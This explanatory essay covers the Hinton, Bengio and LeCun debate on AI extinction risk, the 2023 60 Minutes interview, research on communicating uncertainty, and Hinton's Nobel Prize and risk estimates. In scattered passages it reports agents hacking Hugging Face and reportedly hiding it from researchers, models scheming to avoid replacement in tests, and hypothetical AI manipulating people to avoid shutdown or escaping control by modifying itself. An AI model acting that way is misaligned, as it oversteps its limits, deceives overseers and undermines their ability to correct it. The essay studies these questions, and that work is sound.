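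Hinton replies that nobody can predict text really well without understanding what it is about. Bengio conceded more, telling The Hub that current systems did lack some ingredients, chiefly deliberate reasoning, but that many people were working on them. He said finding them might take a few years or several decades, and asked whether anyone should take that chance. The dispute over what language models can do is a factual one, and much new evidence has appeared since 2023.

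### The claims in late 2026

LeCun's claim that language models cannot use more computation on harder problems has not held up. He argued that they use a fixed amount for every response, but they use a roughly fixed amount for every word, so longer responses take more. A model with a trillion weights does about two trillion calculations per word, or about 20 trillion for a ten-word answer. Since 2024, companies have trained models to write out their working before they answer. A model that first writes 10,000 words of working does about a thousand times as much calculation for the same ten-word answer. It can also correct mistakes in its working, which undermines the assumption that a model cannot recover from an error.

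By late 2026 AI systems built on language models had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Both are hard to describe without the words "reasoning" and "planning". LeCun has adjusted his position accordingly. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul that current AI only replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, because AI companies use software to build better AI.

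It is less clear whether agents have lasting memory. An agent can save notes to a file and read them the next day, but this is closer to keeping a diary than to learning a skill. The model's weights normally stay the same however long it works.

Other claims have held up better. An AI can practise on millions of proofs and programs because computers can check its work, but success at these tasks doesn't show that a language model understands a kitchen. A robot that learned to load a dishwasher from thousands of examples would still not match a child who learns in ten minutes. Success at proofs and programming also doesn't refute LeCun's statement, quoted by HEC Paris, that training on "text alone" will never produce human intelligence, because leading models now learn from images and from trial and error as well.

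LeCun also predicted in June 2023 that language models of the current type would disappear within five years, by June 2028. More than three years later, they are still the basis of the leading systems and have far more users than they did then.

Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, that may not make AI much safer. An AI that cannot load a dishwasher can still break into a computer network, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

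### Machines without ambition

LeCun's second argument would hold even for a superintelligent AI. He told The Hub that baboons, chimpanzees and people want to dominate one another because evolution made them social animals with hierarchies. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone and have no such desire. Among people, those who most want to lead are not generally the cleverest, and he said international politics offered plenty of examples. In his view, intelligence and the desire to dominate are therefore separate, and engineers can build an AI with only the first.

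This is a good answer to films about resentful robots, but it doesn't fully answer Hinton or Bengio. They argue that an AI without evolved drives could still seek control or survival as a subgoal, because either could help it reach its main goal. Even an orangutan with no wish to rule will resist capture. Bengio told The Hub that an AI trying to survive might need to please people or fool them.

The evidence on whether real systems behave this way is mixed. Models have schemed to avoid replacement in staged tests. LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the recent incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That description fits the hacking of Hugging Face better than it fits Hinton's account that the agents hid the hack from the researchers. But hiding something from researchers during one task falls far short of seeking power over everyone, and LeCun can fairly say that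 nobody has seen an AI seek such power outside a test.

### Turbojets and sandboxes

LeCun often compares AI with the jet engine. Asking how to make human-level AI safe, he says, is like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, seven years before one first ran. Nobody could have answered then, because how to make a machine safe depends on the details of its design. Engineers worked out those details as they built the engines, and millions of people now cross oceans without worrying about them. LeCun expects AI to develop in the same way, through systems that start well below human intelligence and improve step by step. Developers would test each one in a sandbox, a closed computer environment, and could switch it off if it misbehaved.

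Hinton partly agrees. He wanted developers to run "lots of little experiments" as they went along, which is close to what LeCun recommends. They disagree about whether a failure will leave people able to learn from it. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, broke up in flight twice in 1954. Investigators recovered the wreckage and found that the metal had weakened, and their findings made later aircraft safer. If an AI escaped control permanently, people might not get the chance to build a safer one. LeCun could answer that early failures will involve weaker systems and do limited damage, as they have so far.

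Bengio told The Hub that he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because people had spent decades doing little about climate change.

LeCun also argues that people will not build an AI they know to be dangerous, because nobody would want to buy it. He told The Hub that engineers in the 1950s seriously planned nuclear-powered cars and rockets, including a US government project called Orion, and abandoned them as too dangerous. But Orion would have propelled a spacecraft with nuclear explosions, which a 1963 treaty banned in space, so it doesn't show that developers restrain themselves.

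Tegmark doubted that companies would hold back. He told The Hub that safety researchers had long advised against connecting powerful AI to the internet or teaching it to program, and that companies had done both. Bengio thought it almost certain that someone would misuse a powerful AI once many people had access to it. LeCun answered that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. His argument works where defence is about as easy as attack, as with spam or propaganda, but less well for an engineered virus, which one group could release faster than everyone else could produce a vaccine.

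These are mostly forecasts about how people behave, and the events of 2026 have weakened LeCun's. In Paris he said people were "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. In October 2026 he blamed the Hugging Face attack on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and said many AI companies lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He called the incidents "totally preventable", and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible. They may well be right, but one of the world's leading AI companies had still failed at the precaution on which LeCun's reassurance depended.

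Another difficulty with LeCun's argument is that jets became safe because many people treated crashes as a serious problem, and he says that the effort took enormous resources. He concludes that AI is not an existential threat because engineers will make it safe. Bengio wants people to call AI a threat so that engineers will do that work. The two could agree about the engineering and still vote differently on the Munk motion.

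### Goals and guardrails

LeCun's design for safe AI would have built-in goals and guardrails, and a world model to predict whether a plan would respect them. If someone asked a household robot for coffee, it would consider several routes to the kitchen. If one route took 20 seconds but knocked over a child, and another took 35 seconds and harmed nobody, the guardrail would rule out the faster one before the robot moved. A language model, by contrast, learns in training to avoid harmful answers, but nothing forces it to check the outcome of an action before it acts.

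Bengio replied in 2023 that it is very hard to ask a machine for what people really intend, and that a small mismatch can grow. Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose the robot considers a million plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guardrail catches 99.9 per cent of those. One harmful plan gets through. If it is also the quickest, because it takes a shortcut that no safe plan would take, the robot will choose it. A guardrail would therefore have to withstand a search that can favour the harmful plans it misses.

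Bengio's own plan faces the same difficulty, because his Scientist AI would also need to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form. It would predict the consequences of an agent's actions so that software could block the harmful ones. Both men's plans depend on better prediction, but Bengio wants to keep the predictor separate from any goals, whereas LeCun would put the two in one machine.

Nobody knows whether LeCun's guardrails would work. He acknowledged this before the Munk Debate, saying that he had a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." Yet he ended the same answer by saying that he had a solution and so was not worried.

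He has also changed his mind about how far developers can control language models. In 2023 he said the models were not controllable and, according to Kahn, thought people might always be able to get around their guardrails. Three years later, in Seoul, he told reporters that developers could fine-tune the models not to give dangerous answers. Safety training had improved by then, but he was also now answering people who wanted to slow AI down.

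### The charge of interest

LeCun's critics can point out that his opinions have suited his employers. In 2023 he opposed plans to license the training of very large models, and said the companies behind them wanted to hold back open-source rivals, which included Meta. Kahn thought it was "probably no coincidence" that Meta had made so many of its models freely available. Shortly before the Paris event, two US senators had written to ask whether Meta had been irresponsible in releasing its language model LLaMA, which had leaked online. It would have been awkward for the company if one of its own scientists had said that AI threatened humanity.

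LeCun now has an interest in a different claim, that language models are a dead end, because investors who believe it have more reason to back his own venture, AMI Labs. Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that in June 2026, while raising $1 billion for the venture, LeCun called Elon Musk's company xAI a "failure" and warned that AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices.

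But LeCun set out his plan for world models in 2022, more than three years before he left Meta. He already believed in the approach when he founded a company to pursue it, which is better evidence of sincerity than if he had adopted the belief when he founded the company. His view of extinction also stayed the same after he changed jobs, although the new job gave him no reason to revise it.

LeCun makes the same charge against others, saying that people with financial interests exaggerate what language models can achieve and that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes extinction risk very seriously. He and Mitchell disagree about whether AI companies gain from their own warnings, which might both impress investors and frighten the public. Mitchell told The Hub that it was "great marketing" to say an AI was powerful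 enough to destroy humanity, whereas LeCun told Forlini it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

Bengio has an interest too, since the governments that fund LawZero would have less reason to do so if they thought AI agents were harmless.

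## The 60 Minutes interview of October 2023 and how interviewers handled uncertainty

The CBS news programme *60 Minutes* opened on 8 October 2023 with a 13-minute report by correspondent Scott Pelley, who interviewed Hinton about what AI could already do and whether it might take over. Viewers saw a picture of LeCun but were not told that he disagreed with Hinton, even though the Munk Debate had taken place less than four months earlier. CBS's *Episode Guide* lists the report ahead of an interview with General Mark Milley, who had just retired as America's top military officer.

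About 9.7 million people watched that night, according to The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 10/8/23* (2023). A football game with 23 million viewers had run late just before, which helped. *60 Minutes* had averaged close to nine million viewers a week in the previous season, and its stories got another 15 million views a week online, Fortune (2023) reported. The next edition, which featured President Biden, drew 7.3 million, according to Adweek. These figures are averages for the whole programme. Hinton's segment came first, straight after the football, so it may have had more than 9.7 million viewers. CBS repeated the interview on 16 June 2024, when The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 6/16/24* (2024) put the audience at about 4.2 million.

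### Seven questions in under a minute

Pelley's introduction was fairly cautious. In the CBS News transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he says that Hinton expects AI to do "enormous good" but warns that there is "a chance the machines could take over".

Pelley then asked Hinton seven yes-or-no questions in less than a minute. Hinton said no when asked whether humanity knew what it was doing, and "Yes" when asked whether AI systems could understand and whether they were intelligent. Asked whether the systems had experiences and made decisions based on them, he said they had experiences "in the same sense as people do". He hedged on whether they were already conscious, saying they probably didn't have much self-awareness. When Pelley asked whether they would become conscious, he said "Oh, yes" twice and added "in time". Pelley's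 last question was whether people would then be the second most intelligent beings on the planet.

Questions like these are quick and easy to follow, but they can make an opinion sound firmer than it is. Hinton had begun by saying that people "may" soon have things more intelligent than themselves. Pelley assumed in his last question that this would happen, and Hinton answered "Yeah." He may have meant it, or he may just not have corrected Pelley's wording.

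Hinton had avoided the subject of consciousness in May, when Hari Sreenivasan brought it up on PBS. He said that talking about sentience "just clouds the issue" and instead explained what he meant by saying that a chatbot thinks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, responded to the CBS interview by publishing the transcript with his own replies inserted. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher in online learning, borrowed the idea in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, adding his replies to both Marcus and Hinton. Marcus asked how Hinton defined consciousness, how long "in time" was, and which kinds of system he meant. He also thought Hinton had contradicted himself, since a system could hardly have experiences as people do without being conscious. Downes replied that a fly has experiences in the same way as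 a person, through activity in a network of nerve cells, and that he wouldn't call a fly conscious. Downes may be right about what Hinton meant, but Hinton never got the chance to explain it on air.

### Robot footballers and a painting riddle

To explain how machines learn, Pelley showed small robots playing football at Google's AI laboratory in London. Hinton had nothing to do with them. Pelley said nobody had programmed the robots to play. Their makers told them to score, and they had to work out how. When a robot scores, the message "that pathway was right" goes back through the layers of its neural network. Correct connections get stronger and wrong ones get weaker.

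This is a reasonable account for 40 seconds of television, but it merges two processes. Suppose a robot makes 200 movements before it scores. The goal shows that the attempt went well, but not which movements helped. The system has to compare many attempts and favour the movements that tend to come before goals. Backpropagation then calculates how to change each weight so that the network chooses those movements more often. A chatbot's early training doesn't require working out which actions helped, because the text supplies the right next word every time.

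The robots could also have helped explain the danger. Their makers set an objective and let them learn how to achieve it, so a robot rewarded for scoring but not penalized for knocking over opponents might learn to knock them over. Hinton and Bengio both worry about something like this on a far larger scale. Pelley had footage of the robots but did not return to the example when he asked about an AI takeover.

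Pelley made his best challenge next, when Hinton said that nobody fully knows what goes on inside a complicated network. Pelley objected that it was designed by people. "No, it wasn't," Hinton said. People had designed the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution, and the algorithm had then produced the network from data. Even Marcus fully agreed with this answer, which clears up a misunderstanding that many viewers probably shared. Hinton gave it only because Pelley questioned a claim that sounded wrong to him.

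Pelley did less with another good question. He asked what Hinton would say to someone who thought people could just turn off a malevolent system, and Hinton answered that AI would have learned manipulation from novels and Machiavelli. Pelley did not ask how a machine would persuade someone who expected it to try. His narration moved from that sort of know-how to the know-how in Hinton's family, mentioning two famous ancestors, the mathematician George Boole and the surveyor George Everest, and a domineering father who was an authority on beetles. The family history and Hinton's retirement took up 85 seconds, according to the time marks on 60 Minutes' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*.

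Pelley also replayed a clip from April in which Google's chatbot Bard turned six words about unworn baby shoes into a sad story. He called the result "confounding". Marcus was appalled that Pelley had not checked whether the story was original, because the six words are themselves a famous story that some people attribute to Hemingway. Downes pointed out that Pelley, not Bard, had supplied the six words as the prompt. Marcus still had a point, because the six words are widely discussed on the web and Bard had probably learned from some of that discussion.

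Hinton's own demonstration was better. He had written a riddle for GPT-4 about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms, in which yellow paint fades to white within a year. He wanted every room to be white in two years and asked what he should do. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade, with a warning that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources and that the colour might be off when the yellow underneath faded. "I didn't even think of that!" Hinton said. The main answer was right, but the warning about colour is doubtful because a decent coat of white paint would hide the yellow.

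Pelley presented the riddle as proof ("To prove it") that chatbots have to be intelligent to predict words. A single success can't prove that, because a system that solved only half of all such riddles would have had an even chance of solving this one. If it solved 20 different riddles in a row, luck would be a poor explanation, because a system with that success rate would do so only about once in a million tries (0.5²⁰). Marcus complained that Pelley and Hinton had shown one success and none of the failures. One of his examples was a chatbot's claim that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks. Downes thought it remarkable that the systems got anything right, and noted that people make silly mistakes too.

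Hinton then said that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". That forecast looks much stronger in late 2026 than it did at the time, but viewers in 2023 had only the riddle as evidence.

They would also have benefited from some information about Hinton's record as a forecaster. He told Pelley that AI was already comparable with radiologists at reading medical images. Marcus wanted Pelley to mention that in 2016 Hinton had thought it obvious that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and that seven years later AI had not replaced any radiologists. Downes replied that American regulators had approved almost 400 radiology programs by January 2023, so the technology was arriving even without the job losses. Hinton had admitted part of this himself on PBS, though not in the CBS interview, when he said that progress on reading scans had been "slightly slower than I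 expected".

### "I'm not saying it will happen"

Nearly all the benefits Hinton described were medical. He spoke about only one of the nearer dangers, unemployment, and Pelley listed the rest in narration: fake news, bias in hiring and policing, and battlefield robots. When Pelley then asked what path would ensure safety, Hinton said he could not see one that guaranteed it. He said people normally get something wrong the first time they deal with it, and that they must not do so with AI.

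When Pelley asked why not, Hinton said, "Well, because they might take over." Pelley asked if he meant from humanity, and Hinton said, "That's a possibility." Pelley asked why the machines would want to, and Hinton replied, "I'm not saying it will happen." He said it would be great if people could stop AI from ever wanting to take over, but that it was not clear they could. The exchange on takeover is 55 words, or about 20 seconds of speech.

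Pelley had asked the right question, but the answer doesn't address it. Hinton had given a reason in May, when he told PBS NewsHour that a system could seek power as a subgoal on the way to some harmless goal. Perhaps he didn't repeat this to Pelley, or CBS cut it. The network did record more than it broadcast. In its companion article, CBS News quotes Hinton as recommending "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread", and neither phrase is in the broadcast transcript.

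Hinton was therefore more certain about what AI systems are like than about what they will do to people. Marcus, by contrast, rejected Hinton's claims about AI's understanding and intelligence. He agreed that nobody could fully rule out a takeover, but he was much more worried about people misusing AI. A second expert could have added most to the early part of the interview, where Hinton's one-word answers made disputed claims sound settled.

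The ending is more careful. Pelley's narration compared Hinton with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the team that developed the atomic bomb and then opposed the hydrogen bomb. The comparison suggests a known weapon, which AI is not, but Pelley followed it with Hinton's own summary: "I think my main message is there's enormous uncertainty." Hinton finished with "we just don't know". Even here he was uncertain only about the future, and he repeated that AI systems "do understand".

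CBS gave the video a title that sounds both alarming and reassuring, *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023). "Might take over" is accurate, but Hinton's answer did not include the condition about responsible development. The condition implies that responsible developers would be safe, though he had just told Pelley that he knew of no path that guaranteed safety. CBS News kept the title for the repeat. The companion article did better by putting his remarks about uncertainty near the top, and the University of Toronto made them the centre of its short summary. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) made Hinton sound more certain. Its headline says that he "predicts" AI will manipulate people to avoid being switched off, but he was answering a question that began with "if".

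### The questions missing from the broadcast

Pelley never asked on air how likely a takeover was, and viewers learned no more from "a possibility" than they had from Hinton's "not inconceivable" in March. Brook Silva-Braga, also of CBS, had pressed him then for both a number and a date, according to *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023*. Pelley asked what would happen in five years, but only about reasoning. Viewers could reasonably have thought the five years applied to a takeover too, and nothing in the interview would have corrected them.

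Pelley also didn't ask what evidence Hinton had that AI might take over. The riddle was evidence only about reasoning. It would have been useful to ask what Hinton would expect to see if he was right, such as a system trying to avoid being switched off, and what would make him worry less. His answers would have given viewers something to watch for in later news, whether or not they trusted him.

Pelley also did not ask who disagreed. He named LeCun and Bengio as "collaborators" who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and pointed out LeCun in a picture. LeCun had called fears of an AI takeover preposterous in June, so viewers who assumed that he shared Hinton's concern were mistaken. The editors may have cut some of these questions, but viewers did not hear them either way.

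Hinton speaks more than twice as many words in the transcript of his May PBS interview as in the CBS one, because Sreenivasan let him talk and PBS used no robots, old clips or family history. But the longer interview did not necessarily give a fuller account of the danger.

| | CBS, 8 October 2023 | PBS, 9 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 minutes | About 18 minutes |
| Question about probability | No | No |
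| Explanation of how AI learns | Robots that try to score | Copies of a model that share what they learn |
| Explanation of how AI could take over | Manipulating people, rewriting its own code | None |
| Dissenting expert | None | None |
| Remedies | One sentence of narration | Several, at length |

PBS viewers heard why digital systems might outlearn people and that superintelligent ones might then take control, but they did not hear how that could happen. On 60 Minutes, Pelley asked about turning machines off and about letting them write and run their own code. Hinton's answer gave one possible way, which was that AI might escape control by modifying itself.

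PBS covered remedies much better than CBS, giving Hinton time to explain his ideas about experiments, safety funding and the pause letter. CBS reduced his proposals to one sentence of narration about experiments, regulation and a treaty banning military robots. Such a treaty would do little about an AI that seized power for itself. Pelley's question may have been part of the problem, because he asked for a path that "ensures safety", and an honest expert could only say that there wasn't one. If Pelley had asked what would reduce the risk, Hinton might have given him the answers he gave PBS.

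Sreenivasan challenged Hinton on the pause letter but did not dispute that the danger was real. Most of the letter's signers feared AI at least as much as Hinton did.

### How audiences respond to uncertainty

Research suggests that interviewers needn't worry much about vague or conflicting answers putting viewers off, a worry that might lead them to avoid these questions. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

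The vague sentence reduced average trust in the figure from 4.52 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. With the range, average trust was 4.31, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Across four experiments, the ranges had a small negative effect on trust in the figures and almost none on trust in the people who produced them. The researchers then tested 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent made no detectable difference to trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and more than 10,000 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023).

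Hinton expressed his uncertainty on CBS almost entirely in words, which people in these experiments trusted less than numbers. People also interpret words like "likely" very differently. A numerical range would have given viewers more information and probably wouldn't have damaged Hinton's credibility.

When Hinton later put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, he was giving a personal judgement, but viewers might easily have taken it for a measurement, like an unemployment figure. Unemployment figures come from surveys, so statisticians can calculate their margin of error, which nobody can do for the chance of an AI takeover. Interviewers who ask for a number should also ask how the guest arrived at it.

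Audiences seem to find disagreement between experts harder to accept than an error range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experiments. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists, which never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019), which reports an earlier experiment with 2,247 Americans, found that uncertainty usually made no significant difference, though disagreement between experts occasionally had a small negative effect.

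Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, partly contradict the 2020 review. They combined 43 articles and found that error ranges, too, made attitudes slightly more negative, by 0.15 standard deviations. That would put the average person who had read a range at about the 44th percentile of those who hadn't. Disagreement had an even smaller effect (0.12), and neither affected credibility.

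The two reviews differ on error ranges, but the effects are small either way. The reviews also measure whether people accept a message, which matters more to a campaigner than to a journalist. Viewers who became slightly less convinced by Hinton after learning that LeCun disagreed would be responding sensibly to relevant information. Hardly any of this research concerns AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard, notes that there is little work on how hearing the arguments changes people's views of extinction risk.

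### When a second opinion misleads

Journalists have a good reason to be careful about adding an opponent. It can create false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence strongly favours one. Climate change is the usual example. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, about 97 per cent of publishing climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, but the public thinks the figure is between 57 and 67 per cent. One reason for the gap may be that dissenters appear so often in the media.

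*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested two ways for broadcasters to deal with this. In three experiments, 887 people read about an invented disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television debate in which someone attacked the vaccine. Some saw three supporters of vaccination and three opponents, and others saw five supporters and one opponent. The extra supporters made no detectable difference to the damage the attack did, but a short explanation of false balance before the debate reduced it. The researchers caution that this may apply mainly to highly educated people such as students, but it suggests that what a presenter tells viewers about a debate can matter more than how many guests are on each side.

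The vaccine debate is a poor model for the debate over AI extinction, because neither side of the latter has a comparable body of evidence. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 medical review, argues that journalists have to distinguish a genuine scientific debate from a clash between evidence and political claims. The dispute between Hinton and LeCun is a genuine debate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a "massive divergence" among AI experts and reports that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Some of them might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who think the danger is far-fetched may not bother to read about it. Ignorance can't explain LeCun's position, since he had debated the subject with Bengio in Toronto.

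Leaving out the disagreement therefore made a disputed view look like the settled opinion of the field's founders, which is the opposite problem from false balance. Hinton's prizes don't justify the omission. As *A dangerous balancing act* puts it, science is not "an argument from authority", and a student's experiment can refute a Nobel laureate. LeCun's Turing Award likewise would not have made his reassurance correct.

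Pelley could have used the sentence that named LeCun to say that LeCun thought the fear of a takeover was ridiculous. This would have taken about three more seconds and wouldn't have turned the interview into a debate. CBS could have added this when it repeated the interview in June 2024, after broadcasting its own long interview with LeCun. The network updated the dates and Hinton's age, but still introduced LeCun only as one of the prize-winners.

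## Hinton's Nobel Prize and the 10 to 20 per cent estimate

Less than four months after CBS repeated its interview with him, Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which he shared equally with John Hopfield of Princeton University. Broadcasters soon began introducing him as a Nobel laureate. By the end of the year they could also quote his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The prize honoured research from the 1980s, and Hinton has described the estimate as a guess, but viewers who heard about both could easily take the prize as support for the estimate.

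### What the prize honoured

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) gives the citation as "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Hopfield contributed a network that stores patterns and can restore a damaged one. He took the idea from magnetic materials, where each atom acts as a tiny magnet and physicists can calculate the energy of the whole arrangement.

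A network of three units is enough to show how it works. Each unit is on (+1) or off (−1), and the network has to remember the pattern on, on, off. A connection gets a strength of +1 if its two units match in that pattern and −1 if they differ. To find the energy of any pattern, multiply each connection's strength by the values of its two units, add up the three results and reverse the sign:

energy of on, on, off = −(1 + 1 + 1) = −3

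energy of on, off, off = −(−1 + 1 − 1) = +1

If the network receives the damaged pattern on, off, off, it checks each unit and flips any whose change would lower the energy. Only flipping the second unit would do so, and that restores the original pattern.

Hinton's Boltzmann machine assigns each pattern a probability based on its energy, and patterns with lower energy are more likely. In the simplest version of the equation, a pattern with an energy of −3 is about 55 times as likely as one with an energy of +1. Training adjusts the connections so that patterns like the examples have low energy.

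The Academy did not mention the dangers of AI in its announcement. But when a reporter asked Hinton that October how he reconciled the award with his warnings, he said the committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"*. The prize citation doesn't support this. At the ceremony in December, Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, spoke of a "collective responsibility" to use the technology safely and ethically. Astrid Söderbergh Widding, chair of the Nobel Foundation's board, recalled the atomic bomb and said that only international collaboration could manage the consequences of AI. Neither endorsed a forecast that machines would take over.

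The Nobel committee could judge Hinton's work on neural networks because it had four decades of results, but there is no such record for forecasts about superintelligence. The prize is good evidence that he understands how these networks learn, which is relevant to his claim that nobody programs the finished system. It is much weaker evidence that he can predict whether a future AI would seek control or whether governments would act in time.

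### What Hinton said about the danger

Hinton learned of the prize in the middle of the night in what he called a cheap hotel in California. Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize website telephoned him soon afterwards, and according to the website's transcript, they were discussing AI risk within a few minutes. Hinton compared it with climate change, where he said everybody knows that the remedy is to stop burning carbon and only the political will is missing. With AI, he said, "we have much less idea" of what will happen or what to do about it. He thought history had reached "a kind of bifurcation point", and that people had a few years to find out whether they could deal with the threat of AI taking over. He wanted governments to make large companies spend far more on safety research.

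Smith asked about the Asilomar conferences, where biologists had met in the 1970s to agree on limits to genetic research. Hinton thought the conferences were a good model but that AI would be harder to limit, because it has many more practical uses than what the biologists were trying to control.

He also hoped the prize would make him "more credible", though he was talking about his claim that language models understand what they are saying. The website's introduction to the call describes this more broadly as a hope that people would take his fears more seriously. By December he was saying something close to that himself. The University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows* reported that he told the university the prize would make people take him more seriously about the risks. By then, strangers were asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced his presence over the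 intercom.

He gave the same warning to reporters on the day of the announcement. He told the press in Stockholm by telephone that AI would be wonderful for healthcare but that the world should worry about it getting out of control, Firstpost reported. At his university's press conference, he said that "no one really knows" whether people can control AI more intelligent than themselves. He urged many of the best young researchers to work on safety and wanted governments to force large companies to supply the computing power, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*. He also thanked Bengio and LeCun for their part in developing the field.

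Hinton's longest answer about risk that season came in Stockholm on 6 December, in an interview that the Nobel Foundation published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He began with misuse by people, covering unemployment, fake videos, cyberattacks and engineered viruses. He was less worried than others about biased AI. Researchers can freeze a model's weights and measure its bias, he said, whereas people behave differently when they know that someone is measuring them. (Models have since become much better at recognising tests.)

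Hinton said that anyone who says it will all be fine is "crazy", and so is anyone who says an AI takeover is inevitable. "We really don't know," he said. He gave no odds on extinction, but he did give a 50 per cent chance of AI becoming smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. He then remembered that he had made this guess a year earlier and changed the range to 4 to 19 years.

Asked what he would have done differently in his career, Hinton said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner. This regret about timing is more specific than the regret about his research that made headlines in May 2023.

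Hinton spoke for about two minutes at the televised Nobel banquet on 10 December. In the text that BetaKit reproduced, he spent roughly a third of the speech on AI's benefits, a third on its shorter-term dangers, and a third on a "longer term existential threat". "We have no idea whether we can stay in control," he said. He added that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first, and that digital beings more intelligent than people were "no longer science fiction". He gave no percentage and did not use the word "extinction".

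### A new way to introduce him

Before the prize, broadcasters had to explain why viewers should listen to Hinton. In May 2023 Christiane Amanpour told PBS viewers that people considered him the godfather of AI and that he had just left Google. When CBS News rebroadcast the *60 Minutes* interview in June 2024, Scott Pelley introduced him as a computer scientist with "controversial ideas" that had helped make advanced AI possible.

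After Hinton won the Nobel Prize, broadcasters used it to introduce him. Jake Tapper, who had interviewed him in the week he left Google, introduced him on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) that December as "the godfather of A.I., Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton". Phil Mattingly used almost the same words on CNN in August 2026. In the notes for WBUR's public radio programme *The 'Godfather of AI' says we can't afford to get it wrong* (2025), the question "Where does he think AI is headed?" follows a statement that he won the physics prize.

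These introductions are accurate, but they leave out what he won for. There is no Nobel Prize in computer science, and Hinton said in Stockholm that he doesn't do physics. In April 2025, in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, CBS News wrongly said he had earned the prize for proposing in 1986 a way to predict the next word in a sequence. The Academy's announcement is about the Boltzmann machine and does not mention next-word prediction. The mistake made it sound as if he had won for inventing chatbots, the technology he was warning about.

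### How the percentage spread

Hinton was using the figure by June 2024, before he won the prize. METR, a research group that tests AI models, published a question-and-answer session with him that month in which he put the existential threat at "sort of 10 to 20%".

The estimate became famous that December, about two weeks after the banquet, when Hinton appeared on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. The former chancellor Sajid Javid was guest editor and had chosen AI as his main theme, according to BBC Radio 4's *Bonus*. Macao News (2024) reported that Hinton had raised his estimate of the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years from 10 per cent to as much as 20, and presented this as a sign of his growing alarm. But he had given METR the same range six months earlier, so he probably hadn't just raised it.

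Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent estimate reached American television on 26 April 2025, according to PPC Land, in an interview with Brook Silva-Braga of CBS. Silva-Braga had asked him for a number in March 2023, and Hinton had answered "not inconceivable". In the 2025 interview, Hinton first said that the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1 per cent and less than 99. Nolan's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he then said he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Elon Musk that it was 10 to 20 per cent, and called this a "wild guess". CBS's own article left out the words "wild guess" and said that he "estimates" the risk.

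Hinton had also changed what he was estimating, from the end of humanity on the BBC to AI taking control on CBS. Later reports, including those in Fortune (2025), Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) and Fortune (2026), gave other versions.

| Date | Occasion or report | What might happen | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CBS interview | AI wipes out humanity | "Not inconceivable" | None |
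| June 2024 | METR session | The existential threat | 10 to 20% | None |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4, reported by Macao News | AI wipes out humanity | Up to 20% | 30 years |
| April 2025 | CBS interview, reported by Nolan | AI takes over | 10 to 20% | None |
| June 2025 | Remark reported by Fortune | AI displaces and wipes out humans | 10 to 20% | None |
| July 2025 | Interview summarised by Digital Watch | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20% | 20 years |
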